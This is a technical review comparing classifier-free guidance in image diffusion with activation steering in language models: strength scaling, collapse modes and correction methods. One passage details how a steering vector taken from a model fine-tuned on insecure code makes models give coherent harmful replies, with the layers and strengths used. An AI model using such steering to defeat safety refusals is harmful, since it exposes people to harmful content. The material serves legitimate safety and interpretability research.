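| α | "the" | "glad" | "ecstatic" | Either joyful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
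| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

"Glad" rises from 0.12 to 0.33 and then falls to 0.05, even though it is a joyful word. A token's probability changes with α at the rate

p_α(z) · [M(z) − average M]

where the average weights each token by its current probability. That average starts at 0.15 in the example, reaches 1 at α = 2, and approaches 2 as "ecstatic" takes over. "Glad" has M = 1, so it gains until α = 2 and loses afterwards.

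Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that this happens to every token except those with the highest M, which keep rising, and those with the lowest, which keep falling. Tokens outside the target concept always peak at a smaller α than tokens inside it, so there can be a range of α in which the target concept has gained a lot but the model still chooses among several words. The peaks also move with the context, which is a reason to set the strength separately for each input.

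The target concept as a whole never falls. If P is its total probability, then

log(P / (1 − P)) = its value at α = 0 + ν(α)

where ν(α) grows at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. This rate is always positive, and adding a growing amount to log-odds gives an S-shaped curve, as in the last column of the table. An S-curve starts slowly if the concept is rare to begin with. A developer who samples a few dozen replies might see no effect while the probability of a behaviour rises from 0.1% to 1%, then a large effect after a similar increase in α.

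Steering also changes the probability of concepts other than the target. If all of a concept's tokens have lower M than the rest of the vocabulary, its probability falls steadily as the coefficient increases. A concept that contains none of the extreme tokens disappears under both strong positive and strong negative steering. Park and colleagues had earlier predicted that concepts other than the target would keep their probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that this can hold for concepts whose directions are nearly at right angles to v, but not for those that overlap with it.

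### The cost near zero and the limit far away

For small α, the same model gives a simple formula for the rise in cross-entropy:

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ · α² · (average over contexts of the variance of M)

The variance is over possible next tokens, weighted by their unsteered probabilities. In the three-token example, cross-entropy rises by about 0.0008 at α = 0.1 and 0.0034 at α = 0.2. Doubling α roughly quadruples the increase, so a very small α barely raises cross-entropy.

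The formula has no linear term in α because it is derived for a perfectly trained model. Such a model is at the minimum of the cross-entropy, where the slope is zero and a push in any direction increases the cross-entropy. An imperfect model could have a nonzero slope, in which case a small push in the right direction would improve its predictions.

Real transformers also contain normalisation, which rescales a hidden state to a standard size before each layer uses it and again before the model computes its logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used this to work out what happens at extreme strengths when the vector is added at every token position. The steered logits are

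logits(α) = W · Norm(h + α · v + R(α))

where W is the matrix that turns the last hidden state into logits and R(α) is everything that the later layers add. Those layers receive rescaled inputs, so R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes. Eventually α · v outweighs both h and R(α), and normalisation then removes its length:

logits(α) → W · Norm(v)

The prompt no longer appears in the formula, so a request for a cake recipe and a request for a bomb recipe give identical probabilities for the next token. Cross-entropy stops rising because these probabilities no longer change as the coefficient grows.

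### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. They steered towards twelve concepts, including evil, lying, sycophancy and medicine. They built each vector from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that the model had written from an empty prompt. In some runs, they replaced the second set with texts that expressed the opposite concept.

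The plots for individual tokens cover the eight that were most probable at α = 200. Most of these rose and then fell, and a few kept rising, as predicted. This selection leaves out tokens that had already faded by then, so the plots don't test the prediction across the whole vocabulary. Steering at middle and late layers favoured words related to the concept, such as "horrifying" and "murderous" for evil, but steering at early layers often favoured unrelated ones. M(z) identified the tokens that came to dominate when steering at the last layer, but generally not at intermediate layers, where most people steer.

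The S-curve was less reliable. At each strength, a judge model checked for the concept in 32 replies to each of 12 prompts. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but the shape was less clear for lying than for joy, and less consistent on Llama 2. In one small model, the score for evil rose early, dipped and rose again. The judge had been counting words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and giving it a stricter instruction removed most of the early rise.

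The judge also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so useless text could score highly. When the measure depends on what the model does, the measured effect can fall again at higher strengths. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered OLMo-2-7B towards refusal while it worked as a tool-using agent. The effect was almost complete at a strength of 30 but disappeared at 43, where the output was incoherent.

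The cross-entropy predictions matched the results best. On web text, cross-entropy was lowest at α = 0 in every model, rose in both directions and then levelled off. Accuracy on MMLU also fell as they steered harder towards evil. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports similar evidence from a newer and larger one, Qwen3.6-27B. Uniform steering towards honesty or compassion raised its cross-entropy at higher coefficients, and a judge model rated the text as less coherent.

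### Why a little guidance helps and a little steering hurts

Guidance and steering both have a useful middle range of strength. Below it the effect is too weak, and above it the output gets worse. But a little guidance improves FID, whereas any amount of steering raises cross-entropy.

Much of this difference comes from the choice of measure. FID scores the images that guidance produces. The cross-entropy test scores a steered model's predictions on web text that mostly has nothing to do with joy or evil. An equivalent test for guidance would take a labelled photograph, add noise, and compare the guided noise prediction with the true noise. If the network is perfectly trained, its prompted prediction already has the lowest possible squared error, and guidance adds

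(γ − 1)² · average of ‖ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ)‖²

This penalty is quadratic with no linear term, like the penalty for steering. By this measure, any guidance does harm. Ho and Salimans reported only FID and Inception scores, so this conclusion comes from the algebra, not from measurement.

Moderate strengths can help when researchers score steering on the behaviour it is meant to improve, as they did in the TruthfulQA test by Rodríguez and colleagues.

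Some of the difference is probably real, though. With a perfect image model, ordinary prompted sampling would match the real photographs, so γ = 1 would give the best FID. Guidance improves FID because actual models are imperfect, and work by Karras and colleagues suggests that the difference it amplifies points partly away from the model's errors. There is no obvious reason for a steering vector made from joyful and neutral texts to contain such a correction.

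The two methods also behave differently when their coefficients are very large. As γ grows, the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions dominates the result. That difference still depends on the prompt, so an overguided image exaggerates what the user asked for. As α grows, the prompt's influence disappears, and an oversteered chatbot ignores the request.

### Why α has no fixed meaning

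A guidance scale of 2 doubles the effect of the prompt on the prediction in any image model, although the best value varies. A steering coefficient has no such fixed meaning, because its effect depends on the lengths (norms) of the steering vector and the hidden state it is added to.

The hidden state's length matters because normalisation rescales h + α · v, so the next layer receives only its direction. If h has length 10 and the push α · v has length 5 at a right angle to h, the direction turns by 27 degrees. If h has length 100, the same push turns it by 3 degrees.

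Hidden states get longer with depth because each layer adds to the running total. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that their length grew exponentially in every model it tested, though the growth pattern varied even within one model family. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that hidden states also tend to be longer in larger models.

The resulting differences in α are large. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) used vectors of length 1 to change the tense of sentences. Llama-3.1-8B needed an α of 5 to 25, and Qwen-2.5-7B needed 100 to 250. In each model, both the best α and the length of the hidden states rose with depth. In Pinto's chat experiments, the strength that produced half of the full effect was about 4.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 2,320 in Gemma-3-12B.

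The length of the vector can mislead in a similar way. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared several refusal vectors, with lengths from 2.8 to 5.9, on Tülu-3-8B. Once rescaled to the same length, the vectors needed nearly the same coefficient to flip the model's response to a typical harmful request. Without rescaling, the coefficients needed ranged from 0.8 to 2.5, so the longer vectors would have looked more effective than they were.

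The remedy is to report the length of the push as a fraction of the length of the hidden state:

relative strength = |α| · ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides by the average length of hidden states at the layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the length of each hidden state as it is steered. The choice makes little difference where lengths within a layer are similar. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), the standard deviation of these lengths after the first three layers was at most 8.5% of the mean in the four main models, and at most 14.6% across all eight. But *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found much more variation in Gemma models than in Llama models, so a layer average represents individual hidden states less accurately in Gemma.

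Relative strength makes results comparable, but it does not show which strength is best. Two vectors of the same relative strength can affect later layers by different amounts, depending on their directions.

### Choosing a strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a rule with two steps:

1. Find α⋆, the largest strength at which the model has not yet clearly degenerated. Signs of degeneration are that a few tokens take nearly all the probability, or that the output hardly depends on the prompt.
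2. Between 0 and α⋆, choose the strength that makes the target concept most frequent while keeping a measure of quality, such as the rise in cross-entropy, within a fixed budget.

The rule still requires a search, but over a limited range. To use it, the developer must also decide in advance how much damage is acceptable.

Raj tested a procedure close to the second step on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj steered seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, up and down in each model, which gave 56 cases. In each case Raj picked the coefficient with the largest effect on multiple-choice questions, provided that accuracy on three capability benchmarks stayed within a budget even at the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval. Raj then froze the coefficient and tested it on new questions.

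| Allowed loss of accuracy | Cases with any steering | Of these, still effective and within budget on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (77%) |

The effect on behaviour carried over almost fully to the second set of questions, where the average gain in probability was 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the first. Most failures came from the capability limit. Raj notes that some failures at the 1-point budget may be due to statistical noise, because a loss that small is hard to rule out with about 1,500 questions per benchmark.

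A budget limits losses only on the measures it includes. At the settings chosen under the 3-point budget, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and rose more where the relative strength was higher. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by an average of 10 points, although the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

The chosen strengths also worked less well when the models wrote free answers. Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. But steering towards refusal left the average refusal score slightly below that of the unsteered models, and steering against hallucination increased hallucination about as much as steering towards it did. A developer who wants to control what a chatbot writes therefore has to choose α by testing it on written answers, because a value that works on multiple-choice questions can have the opposite effect on them.

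## Collapse: four failures that need separate names

People often say that a generator has "collapsed" when strong guidance or steering spoils its output. The word covers at least four problems, and each needs its own test. Imagine asking an image generator for a malamute, and asking a chatbot steered towards joy for a short story:

| Failure | Guided images | Steered text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of variety | Every picture has the same pose and background, though each looks good | Every story has the same plot, though each reads well |
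| Drift to exaggerated examples | The dog is fluffier and more wolf-like than real malamutes | Every character is ecstatic |
| Oversaturation | Colours and contrast reach the limits of what a pixel can show | No obvious equivalent |
| Breakdown | The dog has extra legs or melts into the snow | The text repeats a phrase or stops making sense |

Any of these can occur without the others.

### Drift to exaggerated examples

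Ho and Salimans intended CFG to sample from the tilted distribution, p(x) · p(c | x)^γ. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that it samples from a different distribution.

The reason is the order of two operations. A correct sampler would tilt the distribution of clean images and then add noise. CFG starts from distributions that already contain noise and tilts those. With a subscript t for the addition of noise, the directions that the two samplers follow are

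Correct: ∇ log [p(x) · p(c | x)^γ]ₜ

CFG: ∇ log [pₜ(x) · pₜ(c | x)^γ]

These agree when γ = 1 or when no noise is left, but generally not otherwise, so tilting and adding noise do not commute.

A simple case shows how much the order matters. Suppose each image is a single number, with one class between 1 and 2 and the other between −2 and −1. A perfect classifier gives every number in the first class a probability of 1. Since 1 to any power is still 1, the tilted distribution is the same for every γ, and guidance should change nothing.

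But noise blurs the boundary. A noisy value of 0.3 could have come from either class, while 2.5 almost certainly came from the first. The classifier's confidence in noisy values therefore rises with distance from the other class, and guidance pushes samples in that direction. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that as the guidance strength γ grows, the samples gather ever closer to 2, the point in the class farthest from the other class. They also studied two overlapping bell curves, which have no edge, and found that the samples keep moving outwards as γ grows, at least as fast as its square root.

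In images, this corresponds to the malamute that looks least like any other breed. A little of this drift is useful. Zhao and Schwing suggest that weak guidance leaves some samples where classes overlap, which produces ambiguous images.

These proofs cover only two classes of single numbers, and real images have many thousands of dimensions. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, found that the distortion can vanish in high dimension. They studied two bell-shaped clusters centred at m and −m, with exact predictions and a distance between the clusters that grows with the number of dimensions d. Towards the end of sampling, guidance adds this push to a sample x in the first cluster:

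(γ − 1) · m · [1 − tanh(x · m)]

At the centre of the cluster, x · m equals d. The bracket is 0.036 when d = 2, so a large γ still has an effect, but it is effectively zero when d = 200. In the paper's simulations at γ = 16, samples overshot the centre and bunched together when d = 2, but hardly did so when d = 200.

In this setting, guidance acts only early in sampling, before the sample settles into a cluster. After that, the prompted and unprompted predictions are the same, so guidance has no difference to amplify. The early push makes the sample settle into a cluster sooner but doesn't change how sampling proceeds within it.

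Real image classes are less neatly separated. A husky resembles a malamute in most respects, so the two predictions can differ until late in sampling. Pavasovic and colleagues also found that overshoot and reduced spread remain when the dimension is finite. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) reports that with many classes in high dimension, samples drift to the edge only for "surface classes", the ones on the outside of the whole arrangement, which include both classes when there are just two on a line.

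Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, start from a different picture of the two predictions. Earlier analyses treat the unprompted distribution as the richer one, since it contains every class. Pfrommer and colleagues treat it as the poorer one because unprompted samples look much worse in practice, which fits the argument by Karras and colleagues about CFG's weak baseline. In their model, unprompted images form a single bell-shaped cloud around a centre μ̄, and prompted images form several clusters with centres μₖ, all equally far from μ̄. They solved this case exactly:

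p_γ(x) = W(x) · Σₖ πₖ · N(x; μ̄ + γ · (μₖ − μ̄), γΣ)

Here N is a bell curve with a given centre and covariance, πₖ is the share of images in cluster k, and W is a weight explained in the next subsection. Each cluster's offset from the unprompted centre grows by a factor of γ. If the clusters are at −3 and 3, the unprompted centre is at 0, and γ = 3, the formula gives peaks near −8 and 8.

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and models trained on ImageNet for the study, with 10,000 images per prompt or class at each setting. Stronger guidance moved the clusters along the predicted directions and had no net effect along random ones. Exaggeration therefore occurs in large image models, even though the distortion vanishes in the idealised case with well-separated classes.

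Steered text can drift too, but for a different reason. In the simplified language model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, "ecstatic" overtakes "glad" because the tilt favours it, without any noise. The theory of drift in images therefore doesn't predict how fast steered text will drift.

There is little direct evidence from full replies. A judge model's score has a maximum, so it cannot show whether a reply goes beyond anything a person would write. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, one of three methods for steering towards compassion lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at coefficients of 4 and above. The other two kept replies no longer than those of the aligned baseline. Length is a crude clue, though, because a 1,000-token reply could be effusive, which is exaggeration, or rambling, which is breakdown.

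### Loss of variety

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, proved that guidance always reduces variety when the data consist of bell-shaped clusters and the predictions are exact. They measured variety by differential entropy, which is higher when samples are more spread out. Guidance also raised the probability that a classifier would assign to the intended class, provided that the cluster centres pointed in sufficiently different directions. With three clusters in a line, this probability behaved quite differently once guidance passed a threshold, so stronger guidance isn't always a safe way to get a clearer example.

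The weight W in the formula by Pfrommer and colleagues predicts which images survive:

W(x) ∝ exp(−((γ − 1) / 2γ) · ‖starting noise that leads to x‖²)

The weight is largest for the image the sampler would produce from starting noise of exactly zero. Guidance stretches the whole distribution, and the starting noise would have to be wider to match. The sampler still draws ordinary noise, so too many samples start near zero and end near the image that zero noise produces.

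Strong guidance favours one kind of image without eliminating the rest, because the concentration has a limit. The coefficient (γ − 1) / 2γ rises from 0.375 at γ = 4 to 0.458 at γ = 12, but never exceeds 0.5. The link between starting noise and image also changes with γ, but Pfrommer and colleagues proved that W is never narrower than a bell curve with the spread of the original clusters.

To check this, they chose prompts for which FLUX-Klein-9B produced two kinds of picture about equally often at γ = 1, such as an animal facing left or right. Starting from exactly zero noise gave distorted pictures, so for the near-zero-noise picture they removed only the coarse part of the noise, which determines the composition. They then generated pictures from the same 512 starting noises at each γ. The share that matched the near-zero-noise picture grew with γ, but some of the other kind remained at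 γ = 12. Their main plot shows the five prompts with the largest increases, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

For language models, the clearest evidence comes from applying CFG to logits, which made the code-writing model of Sanchez and colleagues solve fewer tasks in 100 attempts. Activation steering has had much less testing of this kind. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) describes variety as a dimension that earlier work on steering had overlooked. The team wanted examples of bad behaviour for training safety classifiers, so they steered two OLMo-2 models towards toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and unfaithfulness to a source document. They used four kinds of vector and ten strengths, and collected replies to 100 prompts at each setting.

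Variety across each set was measured by how far the replies could be compressed together and by how many different four-word sequences they contained. Steering harder reduced variety. The loss mattered in practice because variety, steering success and coherence together predicted the quality of classifiers trained on the replies more consistently than success and coherence alone. Only 41 of 136 steering configurations produced better training data than prompting.

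This experiment doesn't quite measure the failure seen in images. Each reply answered a different prompt, so the result shows that replies to different requests became more alike, as expected when α grows and the prompt loses its influence. A set of replies also compresses well if each reply repeats itself, so breakdown can look like a loss of variety.

By contrast, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) found in *Want Better Synthetic Data?* that steering at early layers increased the variety of generated texts and often improved classifiers trained on them. They generated training texts in 11 languages, with 20 or 50 texts per label, which is closer to sampling one prompt repeatedly. They steered with one vector for the target language and another for text quality. They computed the quality vector by subtracting hidden states on machine-translated text from those on human writing.

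The direction of the vector probably explains part of the disagreement. Human writing is plausibly more varied than machine translation, so steering towards it may also increase variety, while a vector for sycophancy has no such advantage. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) uses steering to make outputs more varied. It also cites evidence that language models often give similar answers without steering, so a fair test needs an unsteered baseline.

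The parallel with images is therefore still largely untested for refusal, honesty and persona vectors. A direct test would sample perhaps 100 replies to each prompt at several values of α, discard the incoherent ones, and compare the variety of the rest with that of unsteered replies.

### Oversaturation

A pixel's red, green and blue values must lie between 0 and 255. Strong guidance can push the sampler's output outside this range, and software then cuts the values off at 0 or 255. The image ends up with garish colour and harsh contrast, even if the dog has a normal shape.

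Chidambaram and colleagues measured how far pixel values fell outside the range in an ImageNet model with classifier guidance. For tigers, the largest guidance scale that kept every value within the range was 5, which also gave the best-looking pictures. Larger scales introduced visible oddities. For killer whales and porcupines, some values were already outside the range at 5. For basketballs, the distance outside the range didn't rise steadily with the scale, and the pictures were poor at every scale. Chidambaram and colleagues present the range check as a possible rule of thumb, based on 50 images per class.

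Text has no direct equivalent. However extreme the logits become, the model converts them into probabilities that add up to 1, and every token it picks is valid. Hidden states have no maximum value either. They can still leave their usual range, but a reader cannot see this the way a viewer sees garish colours. The next section covers remedies that rescale an overguided image. To help language models, these remedies would therefore have to act on something other than the output.

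### Breakdown

In the example with two separate intervals, drift stops at the edge of the class if the predictions are exact. Real networks make errors. Under strong guidance, a sample first swings past the edge of its class and then returns as the noise falls. The network has seen almost no training examples beyond that edge, so it can be badly wrong there and still have a very low average error. Chidambaram and colleagues showed that for any average error above zero, however small, these wrong predictions can freeze the sample outside the data if γ is large enough.

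In tests on a toy problem and on handwritten digits, γ = 4 produced the best samples. It was the largest tested setting at which the average path did not clearly swing out and back. On ImageNet, no such swing appeared even at a scale of 25. The theorem is therefore one explanation for why overguided pictures become distorted, but probably not the only one.

A similar account is plausible for steering, since a large push can give later layers inputs unlike any in training. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones. A judge model scored the coherence of 200 replies at each setting, with results averaged over five runs. For all six personas in both models, coherence fell at smaller coefficients, and more steeply, when they amplified the persona than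 when they suppressed it. This fits the account because suppression moves a chatbot towards its ordinary neutral style, while amplification moves it towards text it rarely writes.

Standard benchmarks mostly did not detect the damage. For every persona except hallucination, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the replies had become incoherent. Instruction-following scores declined modestly, but only after coherence had begun to collapse. Perplexity rose about equally in both directions in Qwen2.5-7B, although it roughly tracked the loss of coherence in Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU requires only a single answer letter, so it is probably a poor measure of replies several hundred tokens long.

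The result for hallucination is limited because the judge's definition of coherence included the absence of hallucinations, so successful steering towards that persona would lower the score by itself. Given the results for the other five personas, procedures like Raj's, which choose a coefficient by limiting the loss on capability benchmarks, should also limit the loss of coherence in written replies. Izawa and colleagues reduced the damage by steering only three attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) instead of the whole hidden state.

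Breakdown can also make a dangerous model look safe. Earlier research had found that training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran a model trained on insecure code and the original model on the same prompts, and used the average difference in their hidden states as a steering vector. They then added this vector to the original model while it read a request and wrote the first three tokens of its reply.

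With α = 3 at layers 22 to 25, Qwen3.5-27B gave coherent harmful replies to 23% of the requests in one safety benchmark and 35% in another, compared with zero on both without steering. Harmful replies appeared in all 16 categories of request, from disinformation to financial advice. Steering with the vector produced these replies more often than the training it came from, which gave 20% and 29%, and this held in all six models tested. The steered replies also contained less stray programming content, so they would be easier to use.

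Not every vector has this property. When Cao and colleagues built a vector from a model trained on secure code, the rate was zero on both benchmarks. That result is informative because 612 of the 613 replies were coherent.

They also varied the strength on the first benchmark, which has 313 requests, this time steering layers 0 to 15. A reply counted as coherent if a judge model gave it more than 50 points out of 100.

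| α | Coherent replies | Coherent and harmful | Harmful share of coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 63% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The number of coherent harmful replies peaked at 117 (37% of all requests) at α = 2.5, then fell to 40 at α = 3 and to none at α = 5. These totals alone don't distinguish a safe model from a broken one. At α = 1, the model worked normally and almost never complied in a harmful way, whereas at α = 5 it produced repeated formatting marks or almost nothing, with an average coherence of 4 out of 100.

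At α = 3, only 13% of requests received a coherent harmful reply, but the last column shows that most of the coherent replies were harmful. An evaluation of a steered model should therefore report how many replies were coherent alongside the rate of harm.

The point at which text breaks down also depends on how the experimenter generates it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports incoherent output under strong steering, and its experiments used a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. This penalty suppresses repetition, the most visible symptom, but doesn't necessarily repair the hidden states. The breaking point also differs between models. Cegin and colleagues tried coefficients up to 4 on Llama models, which often produced repetitive or empty text at the higher values, while Gemma models remained stable at 100.

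### Vectors that fail without breaking the text

Steering can also fail while the text remains readable. A vector that works on average may have no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigates the causes across 36 behaviours of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using difference-of-means vectors and questions with two possible answers.

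One predictor was how well the training pairs agreed. Each pair of examples gives its own difference in hidden states, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences dᵢ. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between them:

agreement = average over i of (dᵢ · v) / (‖dᵢ‖ · ‖v‖)

If two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0) and the agreement is 0.89. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), but the agreement is only 0.32. This second average describes neither pair well. Steering worked more reliably for behaviours with higher agreement.

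The other predictor was how well the hidden states of positive and negative examples separated. Braun projected them onto the line through the two groups' averages and found that steering worked more reliably when the groups overlapped less along this line. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

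Rewriting the training prompts did not solve the problem. Seven prompt styles produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one style tended to be hard to steer with the others.

Both predictors take little compute to measure before steering, and they can help in choosing α. If the training pairs disagree, raising α to strengthen a weak average effect also strengthens the opposite effect on prompts where the vector works backwards, and it brings the text closer to breakdown.

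## Keeping the push within what the model can handle

Lowering γ stops strong guidance from spoiling an image, but it also weakens the effect of the prompt. Image researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep a high guidance scale and correct the prediction at each step. Most of these corrections act on x̂₀, the running estimate of the finished picture, because pixel values have a known normal range. Hidden states also have a usual range, and several steering methods are meant to keep them within it. Some of these methods come directly from image research, while others are only similar to the methods used there.

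### Clipping and rescaling

Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, and guidance produces an estimate with values 0.3, 1.2, 1.5 and 3. Clipping at 1 gives 0.3, 1, 1 and 1. The last three pixels are now identical, so any detail among them is lost.

Imagen, a text-to-image model that Google researchers described in 2022, uses a gentler rule called dynamic thresholding. At each step, the sampler finds a value s larger than the absolute values of nearly all pixels in x̂₀. If s is greater than 1, the sampler clips x̂₀ to between −s and s, then divides every pixel by s. With s = 1.5, the four values become 0.2, 0.8, 1 and 1. The second pixel is again distinct from the last two, but the first has moved towards mid-grey.

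Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, point out two limits of this rule. It depends on fixed pixel limits, so it doesn't apply directly to models such as Stable Diffusion, which remove noise from a compressed version of the image. It also tends to produce images that lack detail.

CFG Rescale, which Lin and colleagues published in 2024, needs no fixed limits. Guidance increases the standard deviation of the prediction, and this method shrinks it back to that of the ordinary prompted prediction:

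rescaled = guided · std(prompted) / std(guided)

If the two standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.8, the sampler multiplies the whole guided prediction by 0.625. In practice, users blend the result with the unscaled prediction. In side-by-side images from Stable Diffusion XL, Sadat and colleagues found that CFG Rescale did not solve the saturation problem at high γ. One likely reason is that a single multiplier shrinks the useful changes along with the excess.

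### Removing the part that only stretches

Sadat and colleagues traced much of the saturation to one component of the guidance update. Write Δ for the difference between the prompted and unprompted estimates of the finished picture:

Δ = x̂₀(c) − x̂₀(∅)

They split Δ into a part Δ∥ that is parallel to the prompted estimate and a part Δ⊥ at a right angle to it. If Δ∥ points the same way as the prompted estimate, adding it multiplies every pixel by the same number:

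x̂₀(c) + (γ − 1) · Δ∥ = [1 + (γ − 1) · ‖Δ∥‖ / ‖x̂₀(c)‖] · x̂₀(c)

The bracketed term is greater than 1 whenever γ is, so this part acts like a contrast control. In the example images, the parallel part alone increased saturation and barely changed quality, while the orthogonal part alone improved quality without oversaturation.

For example, if the prediction is h = (10, 0) and the push is (6, 8), the part of the push parallel to the prediction is (6, 0) and the orthogonal part is (0, 8).

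| Operation | Result | Length | Change of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the whole push | (16, 8) | 17.9 | 27° |
| Add only the orthogonal part | (10, 8) | 12.8 | 39° |
| Add the orthogonal part, then rescale to length 10 | (7.8, 6.2) | 10 | 39° |

Sadat and colleagues built adaptive projected guidance (APG) on this observation. APG drops the parallel part, limits the length of Δ to a chosen radius r, and subtracts a share of the updates from earlier steps. They limit the length because the CFG update is one step of gradient ascent on half the squared distance between the prompted and unprompted estimates. That distance has no maximum, so nothing in the rule itself stops the estimate from drifting.

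The table compares CFG with APG at the same guidance scale. Saturation is the average colour saturation of the images, from 0 to 1.

| Model | γ | FID, CFG → APG | Recall, CFG → APG | Saturation, CFG → APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 4 | 10.42 → 6.49 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| EDM2-XXL | 2 | 8.65 → 4.94 | 0.57 → 0.67 | 0.37 → 0.31 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4 | 19.14 → 9.34 | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.30 |
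| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 27.53 → 22.21 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.36 → 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 26.29 → 25.35 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.28 → 0.18 |

Precision stayed within 0.03 of its CFG value in every model. APG images also matched their conditions about as well as CFG images did. On ImageNet, a classifier recognised the intended class in 96% of APG images and 97% of CFG images. But ImageNet models usually get their best FID with much weaker guidance than was used here. The results show that APG makes high values of γ more usable, but not whether it beats CFG at CFG's best setting.

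Sadat and colleagues also removed the components of APG one at a time on EDM2-S. Without projection, saturation rose from 0.33 to 0.37, but FID rose only from 6.49 to 6.63. Without the limit on length, FID rose to 7.93. Projection therefore mainly controls colour, and the limit on length contributes more to FID. The limit needs tuning, however, because a very tight radius of 0.25 gave an FID of 7.45, and a loose one of 10 gave 7.97, which is no better than no limit.

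The effect of projection also depends on the space where the sampler applies it. When Sadat and colleagues projected against the predicted noise instead of the estimated picture, the images hardly differed from those of ordinary CFG. Anyone applying the method to hidden states would first have to find out whether "parallel" means anything useful there.

*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (Razavi, Leng and Zheng, 2026) applied the projection to autoguidance, which replaces the unprompted prediction with that of a weaker model. The parallel part measured 50 to 60% of the update's length. Because the two parts are at right angles, the orthogonal part was still longer, at 80 to 87%. Autoguidance oversaturated images once γ exceeded about 2, and the projection raised that limit to between 2.5 and 3.

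Unlike APG, Razavi and colleagues' version projects separately at each position in the image, which gave a lower FID than projecting the whole image at once. Together with a second change to sampling, it lowered FID from 1.80 to 1.49 in their longest-trained model. They report only the combined gain, so the share due to projection is unknown.

### Interpolation in CFG++

CFG++, which Chung and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes how the sampler uses the guided prediction. In a sampler that adds no fresh noise, each step first estimates the finished picture, then mixes predicted noise back in to reach the next noise level. Writing a and b for the current amounts of picture and noise, and a′ and b′ for the next ones:

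x′ = a′ · x̂₀ + b′ · ε

Ordinary CFG uses its extrapolated noise prediction for both x̂₀ and ε. CFG++ uses the unprompted prediction for ε. To compute x̂₀, it interpolates between the two predictions with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

ε_λ = ε(xₜ) + λ · [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ)]

The estimated picture therefore stays between the unprompted and prompted estimates and never goes beyond them.

The step as a whole is less cautious than this suggests. Setting the two update rules equal shows that a CFG++ step ends exactly where an ordinary CFG step would with

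γ = λ · a′b / (a′b − ab′)

For a = 0.6, a′ = 0.65 and λ = 0.6, this gives γ ≈ 4.9. The equivalent scale varies from step to step and falls to λ at the last step, where b′ = 0. CFG++ is therefore equivalent to ordinary guidance with a scheduled scale, and some of its benefit may come from the schedule rather than from interpolation.

### Why length matters less in a language model

The same arithmetic has a different effect on hidden states, because normalisation passes only their direction to each layer. In the two-number example, the whole push turns h by 27° and the orthogonal part alone turns it by 39°, so dropping the parallel part would make steering stronger. If the push were (−6, 8), the whole push would turn h by 63°, and dropping the parallel part would make steering weaker.

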